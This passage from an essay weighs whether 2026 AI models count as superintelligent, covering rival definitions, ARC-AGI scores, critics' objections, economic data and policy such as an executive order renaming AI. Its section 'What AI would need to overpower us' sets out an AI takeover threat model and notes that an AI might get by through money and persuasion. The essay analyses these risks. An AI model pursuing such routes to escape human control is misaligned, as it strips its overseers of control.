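| Bostrom's collective form | As a group, vastly outperforms any existing thinking system in many general fields | Not met | The wave of solved problems in mathematics comes close in one field, but people helped and no other field has seen anything similar |
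| Bostrom's quality form | Is vastly smarter than a person and at least as fast | Undetermined in mathematics, not met overall | Models have made connections that experts missed, but speed and many attempts could explain this |
| Levels of AGI, top level | Outperforms everyone at most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Not met | The same weaknesses count against them; no agreed benchmark shows which lower level they have reached |
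| Smith (2026) | Combines roughly human-level reasoning with a computer's speed, memory and stamina | Met | They beat specialists at graduate-level science questions and can work through thousands of papers |

Today's AI most certainly fails Good's definition, because a single clear weakness is enough. Its failure is less certain under Bostrom's definition, which allows exceptions, though office work would be a strange one, since millions of people spend their working lives doing it.

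The verdict on the top level of the DeepMind grid assumes that "most" means a very high percentage of tasks, which is what Morris and colleagues expect it to mean. If it meant a bare majority, the verdict would depend on which tasks were listed, and a list mainly of exams and mathematics might change it.

Smith's definition is the only one that models clearly meet, and even then only if we accept that performing well on research questions and exams shows expertise, and that reasoning which is excellent in some places and poor in others is "roughly human-level" overall. I think both judgements are reasonable. But his definition is much easier to meet than the others, because it requires a machine to think better than people only at things computers were already good at.

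### Which disagreements are about facts?

Smith thinks that models know more than any person, work much faster, and reason about as well as people, though their abilities are uneven across tasks and their long-term memory is poor. Someone who uses Bostrom's definition of superintelligence could agree with all of this and still say that superintelligence isn't here. They would disagree with Smith only about what the word means.

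Sosin and Good also have different machines in mind. Sosin means one that seems smarter than your cleverest friends, while Good means one that outdoes everyone at everything, including designing better machines. Sosin's observation that superintelligence arrived without an intelligence explosion doesn't refute Good, because the machine Good described hasn't arrived.

We also have to choose whether "super" means better than any one person or better than everyone together, and what percentage of tasks counts as "most". These are choices about words, so test results can't settle them, though a definition can still mislead people who expect the word to mean something stronger.

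Other disagreements would remain after the ban. Researchers don't know whether the best models outperform the median skilled adult at most mental work, but they could find out by running the tests that Burnell and colleagues propose. It's also a factual question whether models discover new results by thinking better than mathematicians or by trying more ideas.

Smith's suggestion that people are already near the limit in judgement and intuition is also a factual claim. If he's right, models will keep pulling ahead in mathematics and coding but never seem much wiser than a thoughtful person. If he's wrong, they should eventually give consistently better advice than the best human advisers, even on questions where people have little information. We could test this on forecasts or business decisions, where we eventually learn who was right, but it would be much harder to test on Tao's choice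 of lunch.

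## Why do critics refuse to call broad knowledge superintelligence?

Some critics accept nearly everything Smith says about today's models but don't think it makes them superintelligent. Others think he is wrong about the models themselves. The results of 2026 have seriously weakened some of these critics' objections but had little effect on others.

### A very good library

A national library holds far more knowledge than any reader could learn, yet we don't consider it intelligent. Legg and Hutter addressed the simple version of this objection by requiring an agent to use what it knows. But people have also built things that do useful work with knowledge, and we don't call those intelligent either.

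Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use what other people have learned. In a market, people do this through prices. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price goes up, and people thousands of miles away buy less coffee without hearing about the frost. The price sums up what countless growers, shippers and shopkeepers know, and no trader could work it out alone. The coffee market outperforms everyone in it at this one job, but it would be odd to call it superintelligent.

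On this view a model does more than a library catalogue, because it can rearrange what people have written, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. But someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants and on the workers who rated answers during the model's training. Farrell and colleagues think we imagine an intelligent agent at the other end because characters are easier to think about than large social systems. People, by contrast, are agents because they can explore a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and come up with new goals, and a cultural technology would have nothing to pass on if nobody did that.

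This account explains well where a model's breadth comes from, but later results have weakened what it says about models' limits. Farrell and colleagues expected models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new. Models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which no market or catalogue has done. The same article does suggest, however, that models might find patterns "invisible to any particular human".

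*AI as Social Technology*, which builds on that article, still calls it a category error to see models as "self-motivated agents in the making". But a system can solve new problems without having motives of its own, and it can belong to two categories at once. A lawyer, for example, passes on what earlier lawyers worked out and is also intelligent. The library objection is therefore a serious problem for anyone who thinks broad knowledge is enough for intelligence, but it doesn't show that models have only broad knowledge.

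### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet argues that stored skill is weak evidence of intelligence, which he defines as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, similarly argue that intelligence is more than stored knowledge, because babies have almost none and still discover for themselves that hidden objects exist and that actions have consequences. One test they suggest for machines is a new game with no manual. A player who learns that water is dangerous on one level, and then finds it harmless on the next, should revise the rule instead of continuing to apply it.

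The ARC Prize Foundation already runs tests of this sort, which Chollet devised. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to another grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version. At least two members of the public solved each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. As many as ten people attempted some of these tasks and only two had to succeed, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. By November 2026 the best model had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

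The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. Players have to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The score depends partly on how many actions they take, so trying everything at random is a bad strategy.

In May 2026 models did very poorly at this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what a single action did but was wrong about how the game worked. Scores then rose very quickly. Most of the standard-setup scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the other figures come from ARC Prize.

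| ARC-AGI-3 score | Standard setup | With the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The memory features also preserve its earlier reasoning between moves and compress the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With the features on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

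People can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the memory features arguably make the comparison with people fairer. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone.

About 500 members of the public had played the games before the launch, and ARC Prize took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its memory features, needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra also invented a compact shorthand for keeping track of objects and plans. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, but Astra was more efficient.

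Cheaper models can do this too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours, using a freely available model and a single graphics card. It had no training on the test games and learned each one by guessing at the rules, trying a few actions to check, and writing down the results.

These games are still small and predictable, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize says that Astra's score doesn't make it AGI. Practice may also explain some of the improvement. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that companies sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. A model that has practised on hundreds of similar puzzle games would have a head start, like the tennis beginner who has played a lot of squash.

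The models' earlier training is the bigger problem for anyone who judges intelligence by efficiency. Llama 3.1 learned from at least 4,000 gigabytes of text, or about 670 billion words at six characters a word. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million by the age of 20. The model therefore needed at least 3,000 times as much language, and probably far more.

That ratio omits what people learn from sight, touch and movement. It also omits the knowledge that hundreds of millions of years of evolution built into their brains, which Chollet's definition requires us to take into account. Nobody knows how many words of text that knowledge is equivalent to. But even a generous estimate wouldn't explain how a child learns English from so little of it, because the brain evolved before English existed.

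In May, a critic could reasonably have said that models knew a great deal but couldn't learn an unfamiliar game. By September, the best models could. Critics can still say that models need a huge amount of preparation before they learn quickly, and that an hour of quick learning isn't the same as months of steady improvement at a job.

### One model against how many people?

Smith compares a model's knowledge with one person's, but people rarely do difficult things alone. A heart specialist doesn't need to know much about skin, because she can phone a skin specialist. Anyone can use a search engine, and people have built institutions such as universities to combine what their members know. A fairer test would compare a model with a well-equipped team.

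The best reply is that teams are bad at pooling what they know. Suppose a thousand specialists each want an hour with every other specialist, in case one of them knows something useful. Each would spend 999 hours in meetings, about half a working year, and would then have to remember what 999 people said. Smith thinks this bottleneck is why groups of people with good tools can't match AI at everything. People have to simplify a complicated pattern before explaining it to a colleague, while a model can work with all the material at once.

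Models can also work in teams, so a fair contest might be one team against another, but we would have to decide how big each team can be. The run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. The same money would have bought more than a thousand human attempts, and people making that many attempts would probably have solved everything too. If both teams had the same budget, a model that outperforms one person might not outperform the human team.

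The comparison also can't be with "humanity with all its tools" if those tools include the model, because humanity would then have every ability the model has and no machine could ever surpass it. The most demanding comparison that makes sense is with everyone on Earth and all their tools, except AI of the kind being tested.

The objection holds up well except for the famous mathematical problems that people and models solved together in 2026. In office work, models still do worse than even one competent employee.

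### What the failures have in common

We would be puzzled by someone who could prove new theorems but couldn't get through an ordinary day at the office, and many critics react to models the same way. They think failures at easy tasks show that something is missing, and that success at difficult tasks must therefore have a less impressive explanation.

Such failures aren't hard to find, even in models from late 2026. According to ARC Prize, Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October, scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who had concluded from the first score that the model was good at new problems in general would have been badly wrong.

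The leading models have trouble with longer work. ORGWorld tests models on simulated nine-hour workdays, in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did best, completing 69.6% of the days. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If Fable 5.2's failures came at random, it would complete all five days of a working week only about 16% of the time. How bad that is depends on how strictly the test defines a completed day, since many people would struggle to work a week without a mistake.

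Epoch AI's tests give some idea of how far the best models fall short of the standard it expects from an employee. Mantell and Stewart describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues report that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% of the available marks.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point that blind spots prove little is a good reply to someone who mentions a single silly mistake. It works less well when the blind spot is following changing instructions for a day, because many jobs consist mostly of doing that.

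The failures are also changing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. He still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, but writes that these gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. This is progress, although obvious mistakes are easier for users to notice.

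An AI system's knowledge can be less broad than it looks. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit two of its researchers made in September 2025 to an American emergency call centre where people could send text messages in 55 languages. The only Arabic the system could handle was Modern Standard Arabic, which Arabic speakers rarely use in texts. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. A Nepali-speaking colleague who tried the system wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Court and colleagues couldn't establish exactly how the system worked, so the case isn't evidence about the best models, but it illustrates how a count of languages or subjects can exaggerate what a system can do for the people who need it.

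The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks AI lacks something more important than office skills. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024), she describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". If "superhuman" means being more than a person in every way that matters, Vallor is right, and better test scores won't change that. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, so a machine with no feelings could meet his definition. Vallor also worries that the word "superhuman" encourages people to undervalue themselves, which could be true however well the machine performs.

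Today's models are too uneven to exceed people in virtually all domains. Their unevenness is weaker evidence that they lack some essential ingredient, because models have closed several supposedly fundamental gaps within months. For example, a critic could have cited ARC-AGI-3 in May as proof that something was missing, but that example no longer held by autumn.

### Memory and aims

A related objection is that models are tools, which do nothing until someone sets them a problem and keep nothing when they have finished. *AGI as Second Being* (Wang and Ji, 2025) builds a theory of intelligence around this sort of concern. It argues that breadth grows out of depth, and that real intelligence must generate new ideas, fit them together into reasons, and sustain an identity over time. In its example, a student says today that the Earth is round and tomorrow that it is flat, and can't explain the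 change. We wouldn't say that this student understands the subject. By contrast, a student who learns that the Earth is slightly flattened, and says so, has a reason for changing position.

Wang and Ji complained that models contradict themselves during a conversation and can't explain why. Agents that keep records can do better. Frieder's system saves confirmed rules, ruled-out guesses and the programs it has written in files that last after the model has run out of room for the original conversation, so it can later look up why it dropped an idea.

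ARC Prize saw something similar when it gave GPT-6 Astra a place to write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way around. It then added programs for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go, and checked its predictions against what happened.

These records help with tasks that last for hours, but they don't change the model, which has the same parameters after its hundredth game as before its first. A system could save its notes and reread them before every job, but the notes would get longer each month, and somebody or something would have to decide which ones still mattered. People do much of this without trying. The claim that models have no memory is out of date, but nobody has shown that the current substitutes work for a year.

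Aims are harder to assess, because saying a system has aims can mean either that it can work out what to do without explicit instructions or that it wants something for itself.

Models have become much better at working out what to do. In ARC-AGI-3 they have to discover the goal of each game. They can also carry out long jobs from a brief request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software as examples. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

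But the designers of each game had put a goal there for the model to find. Likewise, people at OpenAI chose the 4,000 mathematical problems that led to the October proofs. Choosing a problem that is both important and solvable is one of the hardest parts of research, so a machine that couldn't do it would fall short in a domain that matters. Researchers could test this by asking models and scientists to propose questions, then checking years later which ones had led to useful research. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, may cover part of this ability. Faisal says it is due in early 2027 and will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas.

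Wanting something for oneself is separate from being intelligent. An accountant who works only on what clients bring in isn't less intelligent for it, and a machine could be brilliant at choosing research questions without caring about the answers. There may be good reason to call a model without desires a tool, but it could still be intelligent.

### Where a computer can check the answer

A computer can check whether a proof is valid, a program works or a game has been won. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

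Automatic checking helps during training because a company can have a model attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and reinforce whatever reasoning leads to answers the checker accepts. But no program can determine within seconds whether a plan to merge two hospitals was wise.

A reliable checker also helps afterwards. Suppose a model gets a hard problem right on only 1% of attempts. In 300 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of producing at least one right answer, which the checker can identify. Without a checker, about three of the 300 answers will be right, but nobody will know which ones. A system that is nearly always wrong can therefore look brilliant in a field with a reliable checker and useless in a field without one, even if it reasons equally well in both.

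Results from 2026 fit this well. Besides the mathematical proofs and the security flaws, Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Models did less well on Epoch's office tasks, which someone has to judge by hand. The comparison is imperfect, because office tasks also depend on knowing how a particular organisation works. But Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. If so, an average of benchmark scores will overstate how good AI is at work in general.

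There is some evidence against a sharp divide. In the OpenScholar study, experts comparing answers to open research questions often preferred the AI's to those written by other experts. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to create the most impressive thing it could for his readers, and judged the resulting video about as good as a human expert's work. No program could have graded the answers or the video. But one admired video is weak evidence, and matching an expert is far from greatly exceeding one.

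Some open-ended tasks may also leave little room for anyone to improve on human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much depends on chance and people are already close to the limit. If a perfect forecaster would be right 75% of the time and a good team manages 72%, no machine can beat the team by more than three percentage points, however intelligent it is. Anyone who uses Bostrom's definition would have to leave such subjects off the list of domains or accept that superintelligence is impossible.

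Most open-ended work isn't like that. Excellent teachers, editors and managers do far better than mediocre ones, and there is probably room to improve on the excellent ones too. Models haven't shown that they can greatly exceed people at this kind of work. This objection has held up best through 2026, since each new proof is another success in a field where a computer can check the answer. But it is partly an objection to current training methods, and it would be much weaker if companies found a good way to train models on work that takes judgement to assess.

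### If it were here, wouldn't the economy show it?

People who expected superintelligence to transform the world can look at the economic statistics and conclude that it hasn't arrived. The US economy did grow quickly in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.3% (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). But that figure includes a great deal of spending on building AI, and a new data centre adds to output whether or not its models are useful.

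Productivity is a better guide. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would take about 33 years to double.

The distribution of income has changed more noticeably. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may be the first year their share is below half since records began in 1929. AI could be part of the reason, but this share can fall for many other reasons.

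These figures are too early to show much about the best models. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, about four weeks before the quarter ended, so even a very useful model would barely have affected the results. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra didn't come out until November, after the quarter was over.

Bottlenecks could delay the effects for much longer. If a new drug takes one year of thinking and nine years of trials, approvals and building a factory, a machine that did all the thinking instantly would make drug development only 11% faster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. History also suggests that intelligence can exist for a long time without much economic growth, since people with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed.

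People could blame bottlenecks for AI's slow economic impact even if the models simply weren't very useful. Hong and colleagues offer another explanation, that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do in a real job. We can partly separate the two explanations by looking at fields with few bottlenecks. Mathematicians don't need permits or factories, and the number of solved math problems did jump. In office work, models fail to meet an employer's standards before any regulator or slow-moving manager gets involved, so bottlenecks can't be the whole explanation there.

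The objection is also stronger against some definitions than others. Bostrom's superintelligence would greatly exceed people at everything, including strategy, persuasion and organisation. It couldn't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting, but it ought to be extremely good at getting around the delays that people create, and we would expect to see the results after a year or two. Smith's machine has roughly human judgement and a computer's speed, so it could fill in a planning application in seconds but would still wait the same eighteen months as anyone else for a reply.

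## What follows for warnings, laws and moral status?

Noah Smith thinks superintelligence has already arrived, and he still considers its risks very real. Clifford Sosin also thinks it has arrived, but he remarked that it turned out to be incremental. That could suggest the people who warned about it were wrong, if daily life looks much as it did before.

### "It's here, and nothing terrible happened"

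The reasoning is that people said superintelligence could be catastrophic, it has come, and there has been no catastrophe. This argument works only if "superintelligence" means the same thing throughout. Smith means a machine that reasons about as well as a person and has a computer's speed and memory, but the people giving the warnings mean something much more powerful. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many of them expect systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares fear an AI that would win even if people did everything they could to stop it.

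Suppose geologists warn that a major eruption would bury a town, and the mayor starts calling every puff of steam a major eruption. A month of steam with no deaths wouldn't show that the geologists were wrong.

A year without an AI disaster can still count against some warnings, depending on what they predicted. Suppose today's AI either is harmless or has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year, and you think the two are equally likely. After a year without a disaster, your confidence in the 5% theory should fall from 50% to about 49%. That year shouldn't change your confidence in a theory that predicts danger only from much more capable systems. But it would count heavily against a prediction that a machine with expert knowledge of every subject would take over within months.

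This makes the most serious warnings hard to test in time. People who give such warnings can help by naming the abilities they expect to be dangerous, so that others can watch for them.

The same confusion can also cause needless panic. Someone who has heard warnings that superintelligence would kill everyone, and then hears that it is already here, might conclude that today's chatbots are about to do so.

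AI can also do serious harm without being able to overpower us. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Smith worries far more about people using AI to make biological weapons than about AI turning on us by itself.

### What AI would need to overpower us

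In the essay that Asia Times republished, Smith bets that AI could take control of the Earth today if it had lasting autonomy and memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. He admits he might be wrong, but doubts he will still be wrong in three or four years.

A model that stops when its task ends can't carry out a plan that takes years. An AI without robots needs people to lay cables and repair cooling systems. And if people make all the chips and run all the power stations, an AI that got rid of people would soon stop working.

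Smith advises anyone who wants humans to stay in charge to consider restricting at least one of the three. He doubts humanity will try, because there is too much money to be made.

But he argues only that the three together would be enough for a takeover. Restricting one of them makes us safe only if AI needs all three, which is less clear. Dictators get other people to build their tanks and arrest their opponents. An AI with money and a talent for persuasion might likewise manage without robots, at least for a while.

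### Does it matter whether AI improves itself?

Smith's list of what AI lacks doesn't include greater intelligence. In a more recent essay, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he notes that almost every AI safety discussion he comes across is about I. J. Good's idea of AI that keeps designing better AI. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

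The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research, and that each further improvement will need far more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. By contrast, METR, which tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration in the company's progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, because a computer can check many of the results, and expects a similar leap in AI research.

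Much of this dispute is about whether the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each one also takes three times as much work as the one before, the second will take a year and a half and the third two years and a quarter, so progress will slow. If each takes only one and a half times as much work, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven. In theory, an endless series of improvements would then fit into four years, but in practice some other limit, such as the supply of chips, would prevent this.

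If Smith's list is right, slow progress wouldn't keep us safe forever, since companies could add memory, robots and automated factories without an intelligence explosion. But speed would still matter, because a country would be much better able to notice a problem and pass laws about it in ten years than in ten weeks.

### The gorilla argument

The best-known argument for fearing smarter machines is a comparison with other animals. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their fate now depends on what people do. In a 2015 radio interview, Nick Bostrom said that our intelligence gives us power over other animals, and that machines more intelligent than us could be very powerful relative to us.

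Mike Brock quotes this interview in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026). He objects that the comparison makes listeners picture themselves as helpless without establishing which capacities would put a machine in our position and us in the gorilla's. Someone who makes the argument should say what the machine could accomplish and how that would give it power over people who might oppose it. Brock thinks people often use "smarter" to slide between separate claims, from a system being better at some task, to it being smarter in general, to it being able to pursue a future of its own choosing.

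One of Smith's own examples shows how loosely power and intelligence can be connected. When his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger, Smith reflected that a tiger would have killed him. The tiger would have won because of its teeth and weight, even though Smith was more intelligent.

Individual cleverness is probably only part of what gave humans power over gorillas. One person alone in a forest, with no tools, has no power over them. In tests, toddlers did no better than chimpanzees on physical problems but much better at learning from a demonstration. Humans became powerful largely because they cooperate in great numbers and build on what earlier generations worked out.

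If this is right, the argument is about machines that cooperate and accumulate knowledge better than we do, rather than about a single very clever machine. AI has advantages here, because models start with much of what people have written and a company can run thousands of copies of one. But people own the buildings and power supply that AI depends on, and can switch it off. People also design and test AI systems and decide how many to make, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans.

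The comparison shows that a difference in mental abilities can eventually produce an enormous difference in power, even over a stronger animal. Brock is right that it doesn't show that a smarter machine would control us, but it is a good reason to investigate which abilities would give a machine that much power. Smith's list is one attempt to name them.

### How far above us could AI be?

The gorilla argument also assumes that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. If people are already close to the limit, machines may never be as far beyond us as we are beyond gorillas.

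Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned about superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), Brock argues that such amounts have no clear meaning. He draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that an amount of a true quantity must consist of smaller amounts of it, as two metres consist of one metre plus another. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. An IQ of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70, because the score shows only how far a person is from the average.

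Geologists rank minerals in a similar way, by which ones scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz on their scale and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The ranks don't show how big the gaps are. But instruments can also measure how hard a mineral is, and some machine abilities can be measured too. A model can read a thousand times faster than a person, or make a thousandth as many mistakes in arithmetic. Someone who calls a machine "a thousand times smarter" might be summarizing many such comparisons, but should then say which ones.

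François Chollet thinks intelligence has an upper limit. In March 2026 he compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since a nearly round ball can't get much rounder. Such a limit follows naturally from his definition of intelligence as efficiency at turning experience into skill, because there is only so much anyone can learn from a given amount of experience.

As an example of such a limit, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60% of the time, and you have to say which after ten tosses. The best possible strategy, even for a superintelligence, is to call it biased if you see six or more heads, and this is right about 63% of the time. With 100 tosses you could be right about 84% of the time, so the way to improve is to toss the coin more often.

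Chollet says smart people haven't quite reached the limit, but he doesn't measure how far away they are. No one knows how far people are from the top of Legg and Hutter's scale either. A limit on efficiency also doesn't limit results, because a machine that learns no better than a person from each toss can still win by watching a million tosses.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's prediction about election forecasts is part of a similar argument. They think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which people's limitations are serious enough for AI to far outperform them, as it did at chess. In many others, they think most of the remaining error is impossible for any forecaster to remove.

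Even in a world without chance, some things would be practically impossible to predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately lets you forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

These limits are real, but less reassuring than they seem. How much of a forecast's error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows, so a machine that could read millions of private messages might predict an election more accurately. Small advantages also add up. Someone who wins 53% of even bets has about a 97% chance of being ahead after a thousand bets. And an AI that could influence voters might be able to bring about a certain result without predicting it.

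Smith also replies that the universe may have regularities that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, but that AI could find and use. He calls them "cloud laws". His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human conversation and made little progress, and then language models learned to converse without anyone writing the principles down. Perhaps economies or turbulent air are like this too. If so, some of the error that looks irreducible to us comes from patterns we can't see.

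Language is an odd example, though, because people could already talk. It shows that a pattern can be useful even if nobody can state it, but not that there are patterns human brains can't learn. Protein folding is a better example, because biologists couldn't reliably work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to do so from known examples. Nobody knows how many other subjects are like protein folding and how many are like the coin. The answer probably differs from field to field, so AI could end up far ahead of us in some and only slightly ahead in others.

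### The US government renames AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order gave the word "superintelligence" a much broader meaning. Trump had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also held a poll on his social network, and 65% of the more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

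The stated reason is a little like Smith's. The order argues that today's best systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence, and help people achieve what used to be impossible. But its definition covers everything that US law already calls AI, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Spam filters and the chess program Deep Blue both meet that definition. Smith at least requires a machine to reason roughly as well as a person.

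The order changes terminology but leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants as they are, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The firm expects problems if federal documents use different terms from state laws, international standards and companies' own rules. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a department cable extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles but not to legal language. An official there might therefore have to write "SI" in an email and "AI" in an attached contract.

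The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Eight days after the deadline, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still explained the term using the order's definition, which relies on the old statute. Only Congress can change that statute, and Representative Ted Lieu of California has said that it won't adopt the new name. He would reserve "SI" for a leading language model that has reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence".

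Giella found that agencies were mixing the terms "Super Intelligence" and "AI". A State Department web page calls one programme the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

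So far this is mostly a nuisance, and the label hasn't stopped the government from taking precautions. Trump has said that the technology might sometimes be "too super", and Hashim and colleagues report that his Super Intelligence task force gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The more serious problem is that if the label covers even a spam filter, officials need another name for a machine that could overpower them.

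### What would a ban on superintelligence ban?

Some proposals depend on the narrow meaning of "superintelligence". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders also called on Congress to ban superintelligence.

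What such a ban would forbid depends on the definition.

| Meaning of "superintelligence" | What a ban would cover |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Nearly all AI, including spam filters |
| Smith (2026) | The leading models that people already use |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | AI that can significantly outperform everyone at essentially all mental tasks |

The ban would be absurdly broad or too late to prevent anything under the first two meanings. Under the third, it would forbid something companies say they want to build but haven't yet. Someone who accepts Smith's claim that superintelligence is here can still support the *Statement*, because it concerns a different kind of machine.

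But the narrow meaning isn't precise enough for a law. The phrase "essentially all" tasks has the same problem as "most" tasks in Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. A ban on *developing* something also has to apply before it exists, and a company can't be sure what a model can do before training it.

According to Hashim and colleagues, three bills now before Congress or in draft would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to arrange tests of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with these powers could check whether a model helps people make weapons or resists control, and wouldn't have to decide whether it is superintelligent.

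### Can a superintelligence be wronged?

Whether a system is dangerous and whether it has moral status are separate questions. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake. For example, kicking someone's dog wrongs the dog as well as its owner, while kicking their car wrongs only the owner.

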